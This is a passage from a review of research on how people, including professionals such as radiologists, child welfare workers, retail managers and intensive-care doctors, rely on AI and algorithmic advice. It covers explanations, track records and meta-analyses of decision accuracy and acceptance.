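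People also checked less when they were given reasons. Of those who saw an explanation, 55 to 57 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw none. Checking less did not measurably worsen their decisions, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents. If a summary left out the passage that contradicted the verdict, fewer people would be able to notice.

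Questioning the AI is another way to check it. In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions, and later had a chance to ask it more questions. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. They said that inconsistencies in its answers affected how much they relied on it. A reader can spot an inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

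### A language model's displayed reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text encourages users to defer to the model. When a model appears to revise an assumption, the text reads like a person thinking, which makes the model look like something that could be trusted with a judgement. If people also believe the model knows more than they do, they may let its conclusion replace their own assessment. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

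This is an argument rather than an experiment, and its evidence is indirect. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see a Google AI summary click through to check the source. But those summaries don't show step-by-step reasoning, and many people who never click may not care much about the answer.

The closest experimental evidence on experts is mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw short answers. However, they accepted more right diagnoses with faulty explanations when the reasoning was longer, which is closer to what Lack and colleagues fear.

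Removing the reasons would also take away one way to catch errors. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' study said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. A better test of the argument would show people the same answers, right and wrong, with and without the model's reasoning, and record whether they still looked at other evidence.

### Records of past performance

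People can also judge a machine by how often it has been right. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of giving people this kind of information and giving them the AI's reasons, in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI's estimate, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

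Learning the outcomes moved people towards the AI's estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had about half that effect or less, and most of those differences could have been due to chance. The charts also made no measurable difference to accuracy. Learning the outcomes reduced errors slightly, but the reduction was clear in only one experiment.

Feedback seems to have made people erratic as well as more trusting. They went beyond the AI's estimate in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent without feedback, and moved away from it in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. They were especially likely to go against the AI if following it in an earlier case had made them do worse. But they judged the AI on no more than a dozen cases, which is too few to tell how reliable it was. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time will get six or fewer of ten cases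 right about one time in eight.

A longer record can show where a machine tends to fail. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI's prediction, by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, its confidence in the prediction, or its accuracy on people similar to the one being judged. To find these similar people, the researchers trained a second program to predict the AI's mistakes and used it to group the people whose incomes were being predicted.

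The second program correctly distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66 per cent of the time, on data where guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers also chose the test cases so that half of the AI's eight mistakes came with misleadingly high figures. Both the confidence scores and the accuracy on similar people still helped participants judge when to trust the AI, and the latter seemed to help slightly more.

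*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for physicians from what appears to be the experiment that Behzad and colleagues report, although the participants were members of the public. Participants made better decisions when they saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but they did not report understanding the AI any better. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about performance improved decisions, while Gurney and colleagues report that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not help at all. Participants found out after each decision whether they had been right, so they may have learned little more from being told that the AI was 80 per cent accurate.

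The perfectly rational reader in Hullman's argument, who learns nothing from a program's reasons, would still learn something from its past results. But past results can't show whether the advice is right in the case at hand. If a program is right for only 60 per cent of similar patients, a doctor knows she should be careful, but a reason she can check would help her find out whether this patient is one of the other 40 per cent.

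### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can now check some machine-made proofs with almost no effort. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof-checking program Lean, reported in November 2026 that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions under fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore know that a proof that Lean accepts is correct without trusting the model, following its argument or finding it persuasive.

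She does have to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative ones. If an author overlooks this, Lean may correctly verify a different statement from the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Lean also can't check whether the result is new, whether it matters or whether the paper credits earlier work.

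Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof if a wrong sign broke a step, but it would accept a wrong sign in the statement if the statement could still be proved. For the papers without code, mathematicians had to find any such mistake by reading the argument.

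## How professionals respond to machine advice at work

Few professionals can use a proof checker to verify a machine's advice. They judge it between other tasks, often with colleagues, and may have to answer for the result. Researchers have studied these judgments in fashion companies, hospitals and child welfare offices. Staff in one workplace overruled advice because they could see how the machine had produced it. Others came up with their own reasons for the advice when the machine gave none.

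### An algorithm that staff could take apart

At one fashion company, employees who felt very uncertain about a decision accepted more advice from an algorithm they couldn't interpret than from one they could. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports this result from a field experiment with allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, and describes how the two algorithms differed.

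| | Interpretable algorithm | Uninterpretable algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average of recent sales | Machine learning |
| Sales history | Three weeks | Sixteen weeks |
| Other information | None | Promotions, holidays and more |
| Colleagues' part in developing it | None reported | Helped to develop and test it |

An interpretable algorithm and an uninterpretable one each made the recommendations for half of the decisions, and both gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. The algorithms performed about equally well, but the allocators did better with the uninterpretable one when they felt very uncertain. When they overruled the interpretable one, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less.

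An invented example shows how an allocator might second-guess the simpler algorithm. A shop sells 4, 6 and then 11 of a handbag over three weeks. The algorithm weights these weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives an average of 8.1, and recommends sending eight. The allocator can redo this sum and see that the last week accounts for most of it. She puts that week's sales down to a promotion and sends five. If the bag is in fact becoming popular, the shop runs out. If the other algorithm had recommended eight, she would have found no particular step to correct.

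DeStefano and colleagues looked for an explanation in 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They propose two explanations. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject advice because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. The allocators often made up stories to connect the interpretable algorithm's inputs with its output, and then overruled it. The second is "social proof", the tendency to follow other people when unsure. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the uninterpretable algorithm, and this reassured them.

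The experiment can't separate these accounts, because the algorithm that allocators couldn't question was also the one their colleagues had worked on. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the result to the combination. The difference in information also matters, because an allocator who knows that a moving average ignores holidays has a good reason to correct it before Christmas, but no such reason to correct the other algorithm. Even if two algorithms are equally accurate overall, they can fail in different situations. To isolate the effect of interpretability, researchers would have to use the same algorithm throughout and vary separately whether staff could see how it worked and whether colleagues had helped to build it.

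Even so, the lost sales suggest that many of the corrections were mistakes, which favours the overconfidence explanation. The result counts against the popular claim, since experienced staff could follow the machine's reasoning and accepted its advice less often. However, a moving average is closer to a trace than to a justification. In Toulmin's terms, it provides data (recent sales) and a weak warrant (next week will resemble the last three), and an experienced allocator can easily think of exceptions to the warrant.

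### A revenue figure for Zara's managers

At another fashion company, Zara, managers accepted more advice after the company made a number on their screens easier to interpret. Zara holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and a manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. Managers used to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. In 2008 Zara began testing a program that recommends the prices predicted to bring in the most revenue, even if that leaves some stock unsold. In a pilot in two countries, the program raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent.

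*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how managers responded to a program's price advice in seven Zara clearance sales from 2010 to 2013. In the winter 2010 sale, managers set the recommended price in 61.0 per cent of cases for countries where Zara owned the shops, and in 46.4 per cent for franchise countries, where another firm ran them. Often the program advised leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut that managers made was 19.9 per cent.

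The managers already had a reason of sorts, because the program showed a revenue forecast and updated it whenever they entered a different price. But they could not check a forecast until the week was over, and they seem to have kept to their old rule. For each extra week of stock, they were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the advice.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the revenue the manager had earned so far in the sale, as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no measurable effect on how often managers followed the advice. In summer 2012 it added the same manager's figure from a year earlier, so that she could see whether she was doing better or worse. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimated the effect of each change by comparing the two groups of managers:

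effect = (franchise adherence after − before) − (own-shop adherence after − before)

For the second change, this came to about 9.5 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a season in which the program's prices suited everyone better, but not of anything that influenced only the franchises. All the managers received each new screen at the same time, and the own-shop managers, who worked together at Zara's headquarters, had helped to improve it. The researchers adjusted for the number of sales in which each country had used the program, but franchise managers could have been catching up for other reasons.

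Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had previously followed the least advice, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed the most. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared even if the screen had not changed, because unusually low or high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Last year's revenue also doesn't explain why one price is better than another. A manager can use it to judge how well she is doing at earning revenue, and seeing it may have worked by changing her aim. A manager who wants to empty the shelves will reject advice designed to maximise revenue, however sound the reasons for it. Most experiments on explanations assume that the person shares the goal the machine was designed for.

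The adherence figures also don't show how many managers changed their minds because, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, nobody knows what price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

### Radiologists who questioned an AI that gave no reasons

Some professionals regularly use a machine's advice even though it comes without reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, another to diagnose lung cancer and the third to judge bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

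Only the lung cancer department regularly used the AI's results in its final judgements. Its radiologists compared each result with their own first judgement, tried to work out how the two were related, and reconciled any differences, sometimes by reconsidering their own view. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices". For instance, if a tool marked a spot that a radiologist had passed over, she might recheck the scan to see whether it was a small tumour or only a blood vessel. This took a good deal of time, and the radiologists were already overstretched.

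In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought. Lebovitz and colleagues classify both habits as "unengaged", although someone judging by acceptance rates would count ignoring the results as failure and accepting them as success.

The lung radiologists' practice supports the idea that experts take advice more seriously when they can test it, though they tested it against the scan rather than an explanation. A tool that marks a place on an image gives a doctor somewhere to look, whereas a single figure for bone age does not. That may be why the departments behaved differently, but the reason could equally have been the quality of the tools, the seriousness of a missed diagnosis or the habits of a few senior doctors, and three departments are too few to tell. Regular use also doesn't show that the diagnoses improved.

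Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found similar habits when she interviewed officials who deal directly with the public and use algorithmic tools in their decisions. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". They ignored the tool less often and rarely just deferred to it. Understanding the tool was one of five conditions that seemed to affect which they did. The others were what they thought of human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they could modify it, and whether it matched their expectations. She may have undercounted deference, because few professionals would say they just do what a computer tells them, and Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists accept results with little reflection.

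### Risk scores in child welfare

Child welfare workers often have to decide from an incomplete report by someone they have never met, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For each report, the team either assigned a caseworker to investigate or took no further action. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter care outside the home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after discussing the case and reaching a first decision, so the transcripts show whether the score changed their minds.

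A program calculated the score from 460 items of information about the family's past, mainly its contact with child welfare services and its use of public benefits. It did not use the new report. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of entering care, while a child with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance. The screen showed the score and these percentages, but no reasons for the score.

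The workers never questioned a score that agreed with their decision. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called 12 a "very neutral number". They could have used the percentages to decide how much risk warranted an investigation, but they discussed only the score.

Workers paid most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, usually to explain what was wrong with the score. They said it gave too much weight to the past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or left out the family's circumstances. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A worker remarked that without the family's earlier record the score would have been 1, because it didn't account for the injury. In another case, the team took no action despite a score of 19, noting that the parents' drug or alcohol problems were in the past and that the agency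 had already investigated them.

Some of these objections were correct. For example, the program didn't use the new report, as workers had learned in training. Other objections were wrong or were guesses. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the program did not include criminal records. A list of the most important inputs would have let workers check such guesses, and might have given them fewer ways to dismiss a score they disliked.

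The workers also applied their objections unevenly. Nobody complained that a low score left out the new report when it supported closing a case, although low scores leave the report out just as high ones do. This resembles confirmation bias, which Selten and colleagues thought they saw in police officers, but busy people may also look for an explanation only when something surprises them. If they looked with an open mind, they would sometimes conclude that the machine was right. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 made a team more concerned that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a worker to contact colleagues already working with the family, so that someone would look into a new allegation of sexual abuse.

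Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often when the score was higher, and found no association. They treat this as confirmation that the scores seldom changed decisions, but it is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The estimate is imprecise, as a score ten points higher could be associated with anything from about 60 per cent lower odds of an investigation to about 80 per cent higher. Investigations could also become more likely as scores rose without the scores influencing workers, since workers and the program both used the family's history. In the larger trial that the transcripts came from, workers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

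Professionals may be right to keep a decision that the score contradicts. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial with hundreds of child protection workers who used an algorithm in real time. They found that human oversight of the algorithm can make decisions more efficient and more equitable. Workers may have information that the program lacks, and they can weigh goals other than accurate prediction.

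*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, reports that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the tool's scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. The less experienced workers may have relied on the tool more. But the senior workers also sent far more cases for investigation than others, even when the scores and other details were alike, so they may have been more cautious.

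### Four responses in intensive care

Doctors who can see a machine's advice while they are still thinking respond in more varied ways than the Douglas County teams, who had made a decision before they saw the score. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 other doctors to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated patients with sepsis, using real hospital records. These doctors were fellows, who have completed their general training and are beginning to make decisions alone. Each had an AI display for three of the patients and none for the fourth. Of the seven displays used, some recommended a treatment, while others predicted risks, pointed out unusual features of the case or showed what doctors had done for similar patients.

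The researchers distinguish four responses that an ordinary acceptance rate would lump together. They count a response as "acceptance" only if the doctor did not yet have a plan of their own.

| Response | The doctor's plan beforehand | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The same as the advice | Keeps the plan with more confidence | Withholds fluid, reassured that most doctors did the same |
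| Acceptance | None yet | Adopts the advice | Starts to withdraw a second blood pressure drug |
| Adaptation | Partly different | Adopts part of the advice or changes its timing | Waits to see how the patient responds to fluid before adding a drug |
| Justified rejection | Different | Refuses, and finds a reason that advances the diagnosis | Gives a drug that the AI advised against, because failing kidneys suggest a further illness |

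Doctors rarely adopted advice that conflicted with their first assessment. When they did, something surprising in the display had led them to a new line of thought. They often said they agreed with the AI but that it had not affected their decision, and the researchers did not count those remarks as confirmation.

One patient, whom the researchers called Richard, was in his seventies and on his third day in intensive care. He was taking several drugs to keep his blood pressure up and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Diuretics, which remove fluid through the urine, might have helped him breathe, but one doctor said giving them to someone on blood pressure drugs always felt a little bold.

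Every AI display for Richard mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw none. If the displays had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time by an exact test, so the evidence for an effect is suggestive but not firm. Nine of the 12 prescribed diuretics.

Two doctors decided on diuretics in different ways. One usually preferred to watch and wait and hadn't planned on diuretics, but the suggestion was enough because the evidence for it was already in the chart. The patient had taken in much more fluid than he had lost and his breathing was getting worse, so the doctor concluded that a diuretic was reasonable. The other doctor compared the predicted risk of death with and without diuretics and chose the option with the lower risk, relying on a prediction that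 nobody could check at the bedside.

Six doctors saw a direct recommendation to withdraw Richard's second blood pressure drug, and all six followed it. Most of the doctors who saw a different display, or no display, had made the same judgment, so the recommendation may have had little effect. The researchers did not score any plan as correct, so the study also does not show who was right about the diuretics. The doctors who had originally treated Richard gave no more fluid and continued several of the blood pressure drugs.

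For another patient, Deborah, the display moved doctors away from the machine's advice. It highlighted an earlier disease of her heart valves, which would usually be a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further, because a recent scan of her heart showed no such disease, and decided that she could safely have more fluid than they might otherwise have given. The researchers saw no effect from a list of features that the patient shared with similar patients. That fits the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which listing the most important measurements made no difference to doses. Doctors in both studies already knew the ordinary facts of the case, so a fact that didn't fit the rest was more useful to them.

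Thinking aloud may have changed what the doctors did, since people who have to explain themselves may look harder for reasons. The doctors also worked from records instead of treating patients, for about half an hour, and without the colleagues who would normally question their plans.

### Pressures that experiments leave out

Colleagues seem to have a strong influence on whether professionals accept machine advice. Staff at Tapestry accepted an uninterpretable algorithm because colleagues had helped to develop it. In the think-aloud sessions, four doctors dropped their plans when the display showed that few others had treated similar patients that way. A colleague's judgement can be good evidence, particularly if she has tested the tool herself, but it lets an expert accept advice without checking any reasons. Experiments in which people work alone do not measure this influence.

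Time pressure can make professionals more or less likely to follow machine advice. Zara's managers sometimes had hundreds of prices to set in a week. With each additional price to set within a product group, own-shop managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the program's advice, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-shop managers, who worked side by side, felt they had to prove themselves when the work grew harder. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, including reading the family's history, so they had little time to investigate a score.

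Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to take no action "because of the score". That worry can give experts a motive to follow the machine whether or not its advice is right. Zara's managers earned more when their sales revenue rose, yet many still followed the old rule, so a financial stake doesn't guarantee that people will take good advice.

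People who use a machine repeatedly learn how it behaves and also form mistaken beliefs about it, and an hour-long experiment would miss both. The Douglas County workers sometimes guessed the score before they looked. One guessed 8, learned that it was 15, and said she would stick with 8. The workers had correctly noticed that families with a long record tended to score highly, but they had also formed false beliefs about criminal records.

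Cause is much harder to establish at work. The Douglas County workers knew researchers were filming them, and may have discussed the scores more carefully than usual. Staff who open an explanation or habitually question the AI may also differ from those who don't. And if a new version of a program recommends what staff already prefer, acceptance will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

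Random assignment has already been used in real workplaces, at Tapestry and in Douglas County. An agency could randomly give some teams a risk score alone and others the same score with the records behind it, then compare each team's decisions before and after seeing this information. This could show whether the reasons changed decisions, and tracking what happened to the children could show whether those changes were for the better.

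## What pooled studies show and what they cannot measure

Few experiments with professionals are large enough to detect a small effect, so researchers average results across experiments in meta-analyses, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the experiments score decisions differently, analysts put the results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. Researchers usually call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

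### Three meta-analyses of decisions made with AI

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of explained with unexplained advice, those who received explanations made slightly better decisions, by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is about one more correct decision in 100. People with explained advice outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76), so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

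Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias from causes such as poor randomisation and selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies but only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, which could be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) just included zero.

The type of explanation made no measurable difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag did not count justifications or cited sources as types, and the same type can be easy to check in one task and impossible in another, as Fok and Weld argued. The result therefore doesn't rule out that checkable reasons work better than others.

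The participants judged, for example, whether a mushroom was edible or a hotel review was fake. Haag does not report how many were experts, and describes only one sample as medical.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported a similar estimate of 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. The two estimates are not independent, because eight of its nine articles are also among Haag's. Its participants came from online platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, so probably few were experts in the task.

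Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new study might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a wide range. Their analysis includes two experiments by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues that used the same kind of explanation, a short list of rules. When participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, those who saw the rules were right 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for those who saw only the AI's prediction. When they predicted incomes, the figures were 73 per cent with the rules and 70 per cent without, though that gain could be due to chance.

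Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers focus less on both.

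That advice goes further than their evidence. They compared results with and without explanations across very different tasks, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. They suspect that explanations matter with some types of AI and not others, but had too few studies to test this. They also tested explanations and participant type separately, so their result for participant type does not show that experts and novices respond to reasons in the same way.

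| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Results pooled | Effect (95% interval) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Explained against unexplained advice | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Mostly non-experts, one medical sample |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained against unexplained advice | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | People on online platforms |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | Included doctors, students and online workers |

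### Accuracy and acceptance

All three meta-analyses measured how good the decisions were, not how often people accepted advice. Acceptance can change a great deal while accuracy hardly moves. Suppose a person is right in a share H of cases when working alone, the machine is right in a share M, and the person follows the machine in a share r of their disagreements, without being able to tell when it is right. Her accuracy with the machine is then

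H + r(M − H)

If she is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent, reasons that raise r from 50 to 70 per cent improve her accuracy only from 75 to 77 per cent. If the machine is no more accurate than she is, her accuracy doesn't improve. Reasons can therefore have a large effect on acceptance even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues also reviewed their nine articles individually, and counted three as evidence that explanations increase acceptance but only one as evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong.

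The same formula helps interpret two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, both of which drew participants from the same pool. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time working alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People could have reached 69 per cent by accepting 78 per cent of the AI's conflicting answers at random. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time working alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Accepting answers at random can't make the pair more accurate than the better partner, so these participants must have had some ability to tell which of the AI's answers to accept.

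Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern more widely. People and AI together outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The gains support this and are encouraging for experts. The losses are weaker evidence, because people who sometimes reject a more accurate AI's answers will usually do worse than the AI alone, even if they can spot some of its errors.

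### Effects that cancel out

A meta-analysis can also miss an effect on acceptance if reasons make experts accept some advice more often and other advice less often. In an invented example, reasons raise experts' acceptance of advice that matches their own view from 85 to 95 per cent, and lower their acceptance of other advice from 35 to 25 per cent. Three research teams study the same experts but choose different cases.

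| Share of advice that matches the experts' view | Acceptance without reasons | Acceptance with reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | +4 points |

One team reports that giving reasons makes experts less likely to accept the advice, another that it has no effect, and a third that it makes them more likely to accept it. If the studies are equally large, the average effect is zero, even though the reasons changed acceptance by 10 points in every group of cases. Analysts would notice that the results differ, but they could find the cause only if each team had recorded the experts' views before showing them the advice and reported the two groups separately.

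A small average gain may also mean that the reasons had little to add, which is why Jessica Hullman recommends comparing the measured gain with the largest gain possible. A gain of one percentage point is half of what was possible if the limit is two points, but a twentieth if it is 20. Averaging the gains from many tasks hides this difference.

### How many decisions an experiment needs

The power of an experiment is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose reasons raise acceptance from 70 to 75 per cent. To have 80 per cent power in a test at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly

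n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions with reasons and another 1,250 without. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent would need only about 290 in each group, and a rise to 90 per cent about 60.

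Expert samples are much smaller. Ye and Johnson had 20 auditors, Westin and colleagues analysed 32 controllers, Nagendran and colleagues tested 86 intensive-care doctors, and Selten and colleagues surveyed 124 police officers. Most of these people made several decisions, but a second decision from the same person adds less information than a first decision from someone else. For example, a sceptical doctor who rejects the first recommendation will probably reject the next one too.

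Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than different people's and 1 if each person always decides the same way. An expert's m decisions count as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.2 and the same rise from 70 to 75 per cent.

| Decisions by each expert | Independent decisions they are worth | Experts needed in each group |
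|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 450 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 350 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 300 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 270 |

If the correlation between one expert's decisions is 0.2, they provide no more information than five independent decisions (1 ÷ 0.2), however many cases she judges. An analyst who treated ten decisions from each of 125 experts as 1,250 independent decisions would be far too confident in the result. Vaccaro and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating each person's average score as one observation.

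Researchers can do better by testing the same experts with and without reasons. A sceptical doctor is sceptical in both conditions, so comparing them removes the effect of her general attitude. If reasons affect everyone equally, about 100 experts who each make ten decisions in each condition would be enough, instead of 700 in two separate groups. But the meta-analyses by Haag and by Schemmer and colleagues both exclude such experiments, including the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues and the brain-scan experiment by Gaube and colleagues, because what people learn in one condition can affect how they perform in the next. This exclusion may partly explain why the two meta-analyses include so few experts.

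The number of cases matters as well as the number of people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments used as many as 500 different images and others as few as 15, and that their weighting did not account for this. If 200 doctors all read the same 15 scans, researchers learn a lot about how reasons affect decisions on those scans but less about how they would affect decisions on others.

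### Separating reliance from discrimination

An experiment with enough people can still mislead if it measures only how often they accept the machine's decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by counting only cases where the person and the machine initially disagree, and by comparing the person with a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same screen.

In an invented example, three experts each judge 200 yes-or-no cases. When an expert and the machine disagree, the machine is right 70 per cent of the time. Its reasons look sound in 60 per cent of the disagreements, and in those it is right 90 per cent of the time. In the rest, its reasons look weak and it is right 40 per cent of the time.

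| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Times the expert then follows the machine | 60, whenever the reasons look sound | 60, at random | 0 |
| Final decisions that match the machine | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reliance | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Correct decisions in the disagreements | 78 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 12 of 40 |

All three had the same acceptance rate, but Clara never changed her mind. Anna and Ben relied on the machine equally often, but Anna made 24 more correct decisions because she followed it in the right cases.

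Guo and colleagues calculate two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

B is the person's own result. R is the best result anyone could expect from the information on the screen, which is 78 correct decisions in this example. Rₘ is the best result possible for someone who follows the machine exactly as often as this person does. Δ is R minus the result of a simple rule, either always following the machine or never following it. Always following it gives 70 correct decisions here, so Δ is 8.

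Anna has no loss of either kind. Ben follows the machine as often as the rational decision-maker would, so his reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is (78 − 54) ÷ 8, or 3. If Anna followed the machine in only 40 of the 60 cases with sound-looking reasons, she would make 62 correct decisions. Her discrimination loss would still be zero, but her reliance loss would be (78 − 62) ÷ 8, or 2.

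A person with a reliance loss of zero may still need to change how much they rely on the machine. Ben would make 70 correct decisions instead of 54 if he followed the machine every time. His level of reliance is right only for someone who can use the reasons as well as Anna does, so he needs either to learn to judge them or to accept more of the machine's advice.

Meta-analysts can't calculate these losses from average accuracy alone, because they also need each person's answer before seeing the advice. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment that would record those answers. In it, 200 people make 20 predictions alone and then repeat them with an AI's help, with half the people seeing one kind of explanation and half seeing another. This would produce 4,000 final decisions, but only those where the person's first answer differed from the AI's would measure reliance. If each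 person disagreed with the AI six times, and the correlation were again 0.2, the 600 disagreements in each group would provide as much information as 300 independent decisions. That is just enough to detect a rise in reliance from 70 to 80 per cent, but far too few to detect a rise from 70 to 75.
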